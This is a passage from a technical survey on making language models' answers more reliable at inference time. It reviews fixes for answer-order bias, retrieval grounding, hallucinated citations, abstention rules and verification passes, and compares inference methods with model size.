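| Melbourne, Perth, Sydney, Canberra | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.14 | Melbourne |
| Perth, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.43 | Perth |
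| Average | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Canberra |

The software runs the model once per order, matches each letter back to the city it stood for, and averages each city's probabilities. Every city gets the advantage of being listed first exactly once, so Canberra has the highest average. A geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1, would recover the original 0.4 and 0.2 exactly. A majority vote would end in a four-way tie because each city wins once, but voting is often the only option when a provider doesn't disclose probabilities.

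If the model had instead favored Sydney at 0.4, the same procedure would have returned Sydney from every starting rotation, giving a flip rate of zero but a wrong answer.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of averaging a model's answers over different option orders. For n options, rotating the list takes n calls to the model, while using every possible order takes n! calls. Four options therefore take 4 or 24 calls, and ten take 10 or about 3.6 million. Rotation gives a weaker guarantee because its average can still depend on the original order. If someone swaps only Sydney and Canberra in the original list, the rotations form a different set of prompts, and their average may favor a different city.

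Much of the extra computation comes from processing the same question and background again for every order of the options. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) avoids this by processing the shared text once and reusing the result. With 2,000 tokens of shared text and 100 tokens of options, three extra orders would add 300 tokens of processing instead of 6,300.

Shuffling the answer options between calls can make voting more accurate. In *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's voting accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 75.4% to 81.6%, while the accuracy of single calls hardly changed. Shuffling made the model less likely to repeat the same mistake. Its most common wrong answer to a question came back in 43% of further calls with the original order and 35% with shuffled options. The benefit can be larger when there are many options. *Overwhelmed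 by Choice* (2026) reports gains of roughly 20 points from a permutation method on two tasks with 160 options.

On their 41 open models, Ok and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute. It asks each question in the given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and picks the option with the largest product. This takes twice the compute of one call and removed about a third of the flips. Part of that reduction came from questions on which the model now chose the same wrong option in every order.

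Voting over orders also does not remove any effect of the surrounding material. *Judged in Company* (2026) examined systems that save money by having a model grade several items in one prompt. Some verdicts changed when the researchers grouped the items differently. After majority votes over nine orders of each group, 52% to 60% of those changes remained, because every order contained the same other items.

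### Dividing out a preference

Calibration estimates a model's preference for each letter or position, then removes it from later answers. The preference can be large. Zheng and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.1% on MMLU with the original option order, 68.2% when every correct answer was option A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was option D.

Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter depends on two separate factors:

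P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option it stands for.

To estimate the preference, PriDe rotates the options of a small sample of questions and takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities. Every option appears under every letter once, so the beliefs contribute equally to each letter and only the preference makes the letters' averages differ. In the Australian example, this gives 0.50 for A and 0.17 for each of the other letters. The next table shows that preference applied to a new question, which the model answers only once.

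| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Estimated preference | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Probability divided by preference | 0.90 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The answer changes from A to B. If PriDe uses 5% of a set of four-option questions for estimation, it averages 1.15 model calls per question, compared with 4 for rotating the options in every question. PriDe doesn't require an answer key.

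However, Ok and colleagues found that this kind of correction removed almost none of the flips and mainly reduced how strongly the changing answers leaned toward particular letters. Correcting for a single average preference can't fix a model that leans toward A on some questions and D on others. Calibration and the two-order method each roughly halved the variation in accuracy across positions of the correct answer, so measuring only this variation would have missed the difference between them. Calibrating first and then combining the two orders reduced both the lean and the flips.

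Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from families with several sizes between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The letters a model preferred showed no consistent pattern by size, even among models trained on the same data. A developer therefore can't measure the preference on a small model and use it to correct a larger one.

### When attention and output disagree

PriDe also assumes that the preference stays the same whatever the correct answer is. In *Logit-Attention Divergence* (ICML 2026), Xian, Yang and colleagues found that this assumption fails when models choose among images. They gave the 8-billion-parameter model LLaVA-OneVision a caption and eight images, and asked which image matched. It picked the seventh image 49% of the time and never picked the fourth. Its accuracy was 98.9% when the correct image was seventh and zero when it was fourth.

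The pattern of the model's output probabilities varied with the correct image's position, so no single preference described them all. When the correct image was sixth, seventh or eighth, the patterns were nearly identical. Dividing all three by the same preference leaves them nearly identical, so the corrected probabilities don't show which of the three images was right.

The attention weights contained better information. In five examples with the correct image in fourth place, the model's attention peaked at the fourth image while its output favored the third. Xian and colleagues use this to choose a correction for each question:

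1. They rotate five examples with known answers and record how the output leans for each position of the correct image.
2. For a new question, they use attention to estimate how likely each image is to be the correct one.
3. They average the recorded leans using these estimates as weights, and divide the result out of the output probabilities.

The table gives results for four randomly chosen images. Consistency is the share of questions on which the model picked the same image in all five orders tested.

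| Model | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, PriDe | Accuracy, attention-guided | Consistency, uncorrected | Consistency, attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 51.7% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 6.6% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 67.5% | 68.0% | 98.7% | 19.9% | 96.5% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 69.0% | 76.3% | 94.8% | 18.5% | 80.7% |

Low accuracy on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognize the right image. But attention isn't a reliable record of what the model recognized either. On a harder version with similar-looking images, picking the image with the most attention gave LLaVA-OneVision an accuracy of 42.4%, below the 49.6% of its uncorrected output. Removing attention's own position bias raised the 42.4% to 64.4%, and the full method reached 71.1%. The method also needs access to the model's internal attention weights, which providers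 of closed models rarely offer.

### Hiding order from the model

Two methods from 2024 change the causal mask and the position encodings, the parts of the network that introduce order. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, call theirs Set-Based Prompting. Suppose a question takes up positions 1 to 10. Every answer option then starts at position 11, as if each came directly after the question. The mask stops options from attending to one another, while text that follows them can attend to all of them. No calculation uses the order of the options, so the output is provably the same for every order. (This is a statement about exact arithmetic, so the small rounding differences that cause some of the noise floor could remain.)

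*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* introduces the other method, PINE, which lets documents attend to each other in both directions. For each document, PINE ranks the others by how much attention they would receive without position encodings, and assigns the highest-ranked ones the nearest positions. The ranking doesn't depend on the documents' original order, so that order can't affect the result. Both methods keep the words inside each document in their normal order.

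Neither method changes the model's parameters, but both give it a kind of input it never saw in training. With Set-Based Prompting, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, stayed within the range that two ordinary orders produced for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MMLU, where McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 24 orders for some models, the Llama 2 models did at least as well as with a typical order, but Llama 3 did only about as well as with its worst order. The researchers tested no model with 70 billion parameters, so the effect on larger models' accuracy is unknown.

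PINE has results for a wider range of model sizes. The table shows how often models picked the better of two responses in RewardBench, a test of models as judges. With PINE, the order of the responses doesn't affect which one the model picks.

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 36.3% | 66.2% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
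| Qwen1.5, 4 billion | 29.5% | 76.6% | 53.1% | 58.2% |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 61.4% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | 74.2% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen1.5, 72 billion | 79.6% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen1.5, 110 billion | 87.2% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 67.5% | 66.3% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 78.0% | 76.5% | 77.3% | 77.4% |

PINE's accuracy is usually close to the average accuracy of the two fixed orders, with no clear trend by model size. The paper reports larger gains because it compares PINE with a run that shuffled the responses. For both Llama models, that run scored below both fixed orders, although a random mixture of the two should fall between them. On the reasoning questions, the smaller Llama model's reported gain is 8.1 points, but its gain over the average of the two orders is only about 0.3 points.

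When the larger Llama model answered questions from retrieved documents, PINE raised its score by 1.2 points with 10 documents and lowered it by 2.0 with 20. Inference with PINE took about twice as long as normal with two responses and eight times as long with 20 documents, although the researchers hadn't optimized the code.

Both guarantees depend on the user marking only material whose order is irrelevant. If a prompt contains two undated versions of a policy, their order may be the only sign of which is current, and either method would erase it. A question about "the first document" would also have no answer. Numbering the options restores this information, but as McIlroy-Young and colleagues note, it also removes the guarantee because the numbers carry an order.

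Set-Based Prompting also hides the options from one another, which matters for choices such as "all of the above". Hanna and Feng tested a stricter method that asks a model to score each option in a separate prompt. On the 78 MMLU questions with such choices, it was 12 to 23 points less accurate than normal prompting. PINE lets documents attend to each other, so the model can still compare them.

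Training can make a model more familiar with these inputs. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained models on prompts in the Set-Based format and reported better accuracy and greater robustness to reordering. Because this method retrains the model, the result isn't evidence that inference design alone improves accuracy.

### Combining two image positions

The accuracy of vision-language models also depends on whether an image comes before or after the text. *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Gan, Song and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. On MMStar, a test of visual reasoning, moving the image from before the question to after it cut accuracy from 56.4% to 41.0% in the smaller model and from 62.4% to 45.8% in the larger one.

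Their remedy, dual-order contrastive decoding, runs both orders side by side. At each step it takes the 16 most probable tokens from the image-last run and scores each one as

score = (1 − β) log p(image last) + β log p(image first),

with β = 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose the image-last run gives "three" a probability of 0.5 and "four" 0.4, while the image-first run gives them 0.2 and 0.7. The scores are −1.15 for "three" and −0.64 for "four", so the model writes "four" and both runs continue from there. Despite the method's name, this is an average over two orders, applied to every token instead of the final answer.

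The method worked about equally well at both sizes, raising accuracy across the benchmarks by an average of 9.7 points in the smaller model and 9.5 in the larger, compared with putting the image last. Fine-tuning the same models on extra text with images in varied positions gave no average improvement, though different training data might have done better.

Putting the image first in the prompt would have achieved most of this gain. The combined method beat the image-first prompt by an average of only 1.5 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger, and it runs two streams instead of one. An application that can build the image-first prompt for this method could also use that prompt alone.

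Gan and colleagues report similar gains with the image in the middle of the text, but this evidence is weaker. The accuracies they list for the uncorrected middle position are identical to those for the image-last position on all seven benchmarks. They also give β = 1 as a setting for this test. That setting scores tokens using only the image-first run, so results close to image-first accuracy would be expected.

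### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that works out an answer before looking for the matching letter might depend less on the order of the options. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models by moving every correct answer in MMLU to A, then to B, C and D. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". None of the models used its separate thinking mode.

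| Model | Total parameters | Gap, direct answer | Gap, step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3, mixture-of-experts | 30 billion | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3, mixture-of-experts | 235 billion | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 1.5 |
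| GPT-5.2 | Not public | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap in six of the eight models. Li and colleagues conclude that size also reduces position bias considerably, but when the models answer directly, the gap does not shrink steadily with size. A model with 235 billion parameters has the second-largest gap, and the 1.6-trillion-parameter model has a wider gap than the 8-billion-parameter one. With reasoning, the gap shrinks with each increase in size within the Qwen3 family.

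Reasoning was less reliable in other languages. Even with the step-by-step instruction, the gap was 29.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in Arabic and 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese.

Li and colleagues call models with a thinking mode "nearly immune to position bias", but they base this on two DeepSeek models. One of them already had little bias, and its accuracy fell when it used the thinking mode. They also measure bias as a gap that can be small even when many answers flip, because flips can cancel out. Ok and colleagues prove that this kind of gap can't exceed the flip rate, so a large gap does mean that many answers change.

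Hanna and Feng found that telling GPT-4.1 mini to reason lowered its flip rate on MMLU from 20.3% to about 13%. The same instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate from 31.2% to about 34% and barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's, although Llama's accuracy improved by 6.5 points. Rotating the options and voting, with reasoning in each call, gave the highest accuracy in seven of their eight combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning and voting therefore seem to complement each other, but combining them requires several long answers per question.

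Reasoning can also increase order-sensitivity. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, the 9-billion-parameter model's answers to questions about social groups flipped more often with thinking enabled. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested economic choices in four models with 8 billion or 9 billion parameters and found that step-by-step reasoning made the estimated position bias roughly 3 to 15 times as strong, and reversed its direction in one model. Part of the increase may have occurred because reasoning usually made the models' choices less random overall.

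These results may differ from those on MMLU because a preference between two gambles has no correct answer, so a model can justify whichever option it was already more likely to choose. Step-by-step reasoning also didn't help consistently in Xian and colleagues' test with four images. It raised InternVL3's accuracy from 69.0% to 78.0% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 67.5% to 45.4%.

More capable models can identify the right reason for a choice and still choose differently when the order of the options changes. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original research design and a copy with a deliberate flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often picked the original in only one of the two orders. In 92% of those cases, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw, so it wasn't simply guessing. When the original came second, several models also reasoned for longer and reported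 less confidence, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

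## Changing how a fixed model uses evidence

Averaging over input orders can make a model's answers more consistent, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Developers can instead give the model documents, have it check its work, or let it decline to answer. These methods also leave the model's parameters unchanged, and each reduces some grounding failures more than others.

### Where retrieval can fail

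Retrieval augmentation usually has four steps:

1. Software turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of documents or passages.
3. The software places the top results in the model's context.
4. The model writes an answer, often with citations.

Suppose a nurse asks for a drug's maximum daily dose for a child. The system could fail in at least four ways.

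| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Search finds nothing relevant | The results contain only guidelines for adults. |
| The model ignores relevant text | The children's guideline is in the context, but the model gives a dose it remembers from training. |
| The model misreads relevant text | The model takes the number from the row for adults. |
| The citation doesn't support the claim | The model gives the right dose but cites a paper that never mentions it. |

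A better search engine can fix the first failure but not the other three. The fourth can occur even when the answer is true, so a test that grades only the answer will miss it.

An overall error rate combines errors from poor search with errors from poor reading. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates them by checking whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer each question, then counting errors separately for the questions where it does and where it doesn't. In this hypothetical example, a system answers 100 questions.

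| Retrieved text | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 70 | 63 | 5 | 2 |
| Insufficient | 30 | 8 | 17 | 5 |

Perfect reading would prevent only 5 of the system's 22 wrong answers. Preventing the other 17 would require better search or more abstention. Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would prevent all 17, but it would also lose the 8 right answers that the model remembered or guessed.

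Joren and colleagues found that larger models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often hallucinated or abstained even with sufficient context.

Relevant passages reduce false answers when they reach the model. In a randomized experiment, Chlon and colleagues varied how many of the four passages in a prompt supported the answer. Going from none to three raised the share of questions answered by 37.5 percentage points and accuracy on those answers by 45.6 points, and lowered the hallucination rate by 17.6 points. The gain came from the passages' content, since their number stayed the same.

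### Search in long conversations

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models with real web search. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and each is followed by two more questions. Models must cite a source for their factual claims. An automated judge then searches the web, opens the cited source and checks whether it supports the claim.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each field except coding and judged up to five randomly chosen claims per response. In coding, they used 200 conversations, and the judge flagged a whole response if it contained any invented installation step, import or function call. The average across fields therefore mixes a rate per claim with a rate per response.

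A true claim with the wrong citation still counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 84% doesn't mean 84% of the claims were false. The table shows hallucination rates for two models with and without search. GPT-5.2 ran in thinking mode both times.

| Field | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with search | Opus 4.5 alone | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
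| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate by 15.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 29.8 points for Opus 4.5. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus 4.5 on coding, but both increases are small enough to be chance. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may make better use of search results.

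For research questions, *HalluHard* separates two kinds of failure. In a reference failure, the citation is bad, for example because the paper doesn't exist. In a content-grounding failure, the cited source doesn't support the claim. Many claims fail both ways, since a nonexistent paper can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the total gives the share of claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them.

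| Model | Bad reference | Real source, claim not supported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references in both models, but GPT-5.2 still attached nearly half of its claims to real sources that didn't support them. It became somewhat more reliable in this respect, because more of its claims had a real source with search. Among claims with a real source, the share without support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

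Some of these failures may involve text that the model never saw. The models could find a paper through search but couldn't open its PDF, whereas the judge could read the whole file. *HalluHard* also found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT, which more often retrieved research papers. Part of Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore come from using sources that were easier to open rather than from reading them more carefully.

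In long conversations, the model's earlier mistakes stay in its context and can recur. In the three fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. In coding, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A system that checked references after each turn could remove incorrect ones before the model reused them.

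### Permission to leave a blank

An easier change is to tell the model that it may leave a question unanswered. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested this on September 27, 2026, by asking 16 models to extract facts such as prices and authors from web pages. Each test used two versions of a page, one with the answer and one without. Both contained a decoy, such as "Was $493.00" where the current price should be. The score is how often a model invented an answer when the page had none.

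With the task description alone, the models invented a value 70.7% of the time. Adding an instruction to use "null" for missing values and not to guess cut the rate to 20.2%. The rate fell for every model; Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 of 36 cases to 1, and Solar Pro 4 went from 35 to 19. Three paid extraction services given the same instruction still invented between 23% and 67% of the missing values.

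Earn an Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI services, ran each model only once on about 36 scored pages, so the exact ranking is unreliable. The overall drop is far too large to be chance. But the score covers only the pages without an answer, so a model could get a perfect score by returning "null" every time. The instruction both permits blanks and forbids guessing, and the test can't show which part made the difference.

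### A gate that uses reordered evidence

A system can also decide for itself when to abstain. Chlon and colleagues, who derived the limit on how far answers can spread across orderings, also propose a rule that uses this spread as a warning sign. Their gate is for decisions that someone can check, such as whether a set of passages supports a claim. It works as follows:

1. Put the passages in several random orders and run the model on each.
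2. For each order k, record q_k, the probability that the model gives to the correct outcome. An outside reference, such as an answer key, a database or a software test, determines which outcome is correct.
3. Calculate the "information budget", which is the average of −log q_k when the reference is certain.
4. Calculate the required information from the target reliability p* and the lowest of the probabilities, q_lo:

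required = p* log(p*/q_lo) + (1 − p*) log((1 − p*)/(1 − q_lo)).

5. Answer if the budget is at least as large as the requirement. Otherwise abstain or look for more evidence.

The next table applies these formulas to four hypothetical questions with three orders each and a target reliability of 95%.

| Probability of the correct answer in each order | Budget | Required | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
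| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 6.3 | Answer |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.49 | Abstain |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.99 | 1.15 | Answer |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | Abstain |

The first two decisions are sensible, since the gate answers when the model is consistently right and abstains when one order changes the model's answer. But it also answers the third question, on which the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 in every order. On the fourth, it abstains although the model is almost certain of the right answer, because the required information grows again once q_lo exceeds the target. A developer could fix the fourth decision by always answering when q_lo is above the target, but this would not fix the third, because the gate detects disagreement between orders rather than error.

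The name "information budget" is also misleading, because the budget is larger when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. In the four-passage experiment, the budget fell by 0.375 nats with each supporting passage, even though the gate favors answering when the budget is large.

To test the gate, Chlon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and gave it 528 new questions, each in six orders. They report a hallucination rate of 0.0% to 0.7%, an abstention rate of 24.1%, and 80.5% accuracy on the questions the model attempted. Out of every 100 questions, the system declined about 24, answered about 61 correctly and answered about 15 wrongly. The hallucination rate can be near zero despite these wrong answers because it uses a separate yes/no criterion, not the correctness of the answer.

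The gate in this test also took its reference from the answer key, which a system doesn't have when a user asks a new question. Chlon and colleagues suggest using a database or a rules engine as the reference in real use. But if the database already contains the answer, the system could return it without running the model. The gate makes more sense for drafts of code, because a software test can detect a faulty program without containing a correct one. According to the work's summary for a general audience, the goal is not to solve hallucination in open-ended text.

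A simpler rule doesn't need a reference. The system asks the question in several orders and answers only if enough results agree. The table shows how this might work on 100 hypothetical questions.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 77 | 23 | 0 | 23% |
| Answer if most orders agree | 72 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| Answer only if all orders agree | 57 | 3 | 40 | 5% |

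Compared with always answering, the strictest rule avoids 20 wrong answers but also gives up 20 right ones. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points, and declining scores zero. Always answering is best if c is below 0.5, the middle rule is best between 0.5 and 1.5, and the strictest rule is best above 1.5. A medical system and a trivia game could therefore need different rules even if they used the same model.

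### Asking the model to check its answer

Another common remedy is a verification pass, in which the model sees its first answer and decides whether to change it. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested this on five models and on people. Neither the models nor the people received new information between the two passes. The three tasks were answering 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, reasoning about time, and predicting the star rating that went with a film review. The rating error in the table is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

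| | Mathematics, first and second pass | Time, first and second pass | Rating error, first and second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0%, 74.3% | 45.6%, 46.4% | 1.76, 1.86 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 77.6%, 77.5% | 49.2%, 48.4% | 2.01, 2.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9%, 81.5% | 53.6%, 54.8% | 1.59, 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1%, 78.7% | 52.8%, 52.8% | 1.76, 2.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8%, 95.3% | 53.6%, 52.0% | 1.79, 1.94 |
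| People, average | 83.0%, 88.0% | 38.2%, 40.0% | 2.43, 2.00 |

The models' accuracy barely changed on the first two tasks, and their ratings got worse in every case. People improved on all three tasks. When the researchers repeated the mathematics test ten times, no model did significantly better by revising its answer than by generating a new one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly but significantly worse. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but they made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2.

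Tao and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer without outside information. That claim is too strong, because people improved under the same conditions. The mathematics questions also contain everything needed to solve them, so a second attempt could in principle find the answer by using that information better. The results show only that these models didn't do so reliably when asked to reconsider.

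A verification pass needs access to evidence to catch errors caused by missing facts, as *HalluHard*'s judge has when it opens the cited sources. None of the three tasks tests recall, but a model that never learned someone's birthday has nothing to compare its first guess with. A stronger model can also act as the checker. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five at mathematics, often improved the other models' mathematics answers. Chakrabarti's method of preventing further errors after a false statement also depends on a stronger model.

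### Longer reasoning on factual questions

Longer reasoning has better results in medicine. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks and found that step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining errors attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to missing knowledge.

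Kim and colleagues count logically inconsistent answers as hallucinations, along with false and unsupported ones. Reasoning can directly reduce inconsistency, so it may help less on tests that mainly require recalling obscure facts or citing sources.

*HalluHard* found a less consistent benefit on its legal questions, which the models answered without search. The last column is an estimate based on the hallucination rate and the number of claims judged.

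| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims judged | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 |

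Some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but more effort didn't always help. As Opus 4.5's reasoning effort increased, the share of its claims that were unsupported fell slightly, but the number of unsupported claims rose by 19% because the model made more claims. The true increase could be larger, since the judge looked at no more than five claims per response.

DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better overall with reasoning than without it, and its hallucination rate in coding rose from 67.8% to 74.6%. GPT-5.2's rate on medical guidelines also rose slightly with reasoning, from 72.7% to 74.0%.

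Reasoning can also make a model abstain more or less often, depending on the model. *HalluHard* includes a separate test of 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as little-known paintings and papers that don't exist. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, especially on obscure subjects, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less.

In the same test, models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a model may have seen a little about an obscure subject in training, enough to encourage a guess but not a correct answer. Dasu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models accepted most invented package names. Their prompts asked for working code that used the package, which may have encouraged the models to assume the package existed.

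### Which failures each change can reach

The evidence points to different uses for these changes.

| Change | Failures it can reduce | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Missing facts and invented references | Claims that the cited source doesn't support |
| Permission to abstain | Guesses made when evidence is missing | Errors the model is confident about |
| Agreement across orders | Answers that depend on the order of the evidence | Errors repeated in every order |
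| Verification pass without new evidence | No consistent benefit in the tests above | Missing facts |
| Longer reasoning | Faulty inferences from available information | Obscure facts and, in some models, bad citations |

Joren and colleagues' results suggest that larger models gain more from good evidence because they are better at using a sufficient context. Failed searches can also hurt larger models more if they answer anyway. *HalluHard* reports web search results only for flagship models, so it can't confirm this pattern. Without search, hallucination rates on legal cases fell with model size, from 77.3% for GPT-5 nano to 63.5% for GPT-5 mini and 52.8% for GPT-5. On medical guidelines the rates were 95.3%, 92.7% and 92.8%, so using a larger model helped little in citing them from memory.

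Permission to abstain worked about equally well across model tiers in the web-page test. Earn an Honest Dollar found that it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's invented values from 30 of 36 to 6, and those of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna from 28 to 7. The effect differed more between two models of similar size. Invented values fell from 30 to 7 for Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, and from 26 to 13 for Gemma 4, which has 31 billion. With so few pages, part of that difference could be chance.

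## Comparing inference design with model size directly

Most of the experiments above changed either a model's size or its inference design. To find out whether design matters as much as size, researchers have to vary both and compare the effects using a common measure, such as results at equal compute or equal cost, or the share of the variation in scores that each factor explains. The answer can depend on the measure. Most direct comparisons test mathematics, programming or other multi-step tasks rather than order-sensitivity or grounding.

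### Trading size for computation

The early comparisons involved retrieval. In 2021, DeepMind's 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO, which looks up passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens, predicted text about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2022, Meta's 11-billion-parameter Atlas beat Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM by about 3 points on Natural Questions after training on 64 examples. Both teams trained their models to use retrieved text, so these results don't separate the effect of inference design from that of training.

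In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether extra computation while answering could replace a larger model. On problems a small model already solved some of the time, the small model with extra computation could outperform a model 14 times larger at equal total compute.

Whether two designs use equal compute depends on how much people use the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual approximations that training takes about 6ND operations for N parameters and D training tokens, and that processing each token afterward takes about 2N. Training a model with 10 billion parameters instead of 140 billion, on 200 billion tokens either way, saves 1.56 × 10^23 operations, which the developer can spend on longer or repeated answers.

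| Tokens the larger model would process in its lifetime | Tokens the smaller model can process for each of these |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 794 |
| 1 trillion | 22 |
| 100 trillion | 14 |

The smaller model can make hundreds of attempts at each question with light use, but about 14 with heavy use, when the savings from training hardly matter.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. The search relied on a process reward model, a second model that scores the steps of a solution. The best search method depended on both models and on the difficulty of the problem. Mathematics suits this approach better than factual recall does, because the question contains everything needed to work out the answer.

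Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates from earlier work that ten times more compute at inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more compute in pretraining. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows with the square root of training compute, so this is equivalent to using a model 1.8 to 3.2 times larger. But running a dense model ten times larger also takes ten times more compute per token, so someone who already has both models would usually do better to run the larger one. Extra inference makes more sense when nobody can afford to train the larger model, or when only a few hard questions need the extra compute. Ord also warns that many inference methods reach a plateau that more compute cannot overcome.

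### Why voting stops helping

Majority voting shows how such a plateau arises. Suppose a model answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time, and a system asks each question several times and takes the most common answer. With five votes, the result is wrong when at least three are wrong. If the samples fail independently, the probability of this is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 5.8%. In the last column of the table, the model instead always gets the same 10% of questions wrong and is right 88.9% of the time on the rest, so a single sample is still right 80% of the time.

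| Samples | Error rate, independent failures | Error rate, 10% of questions always wrong |
|---|---|---|
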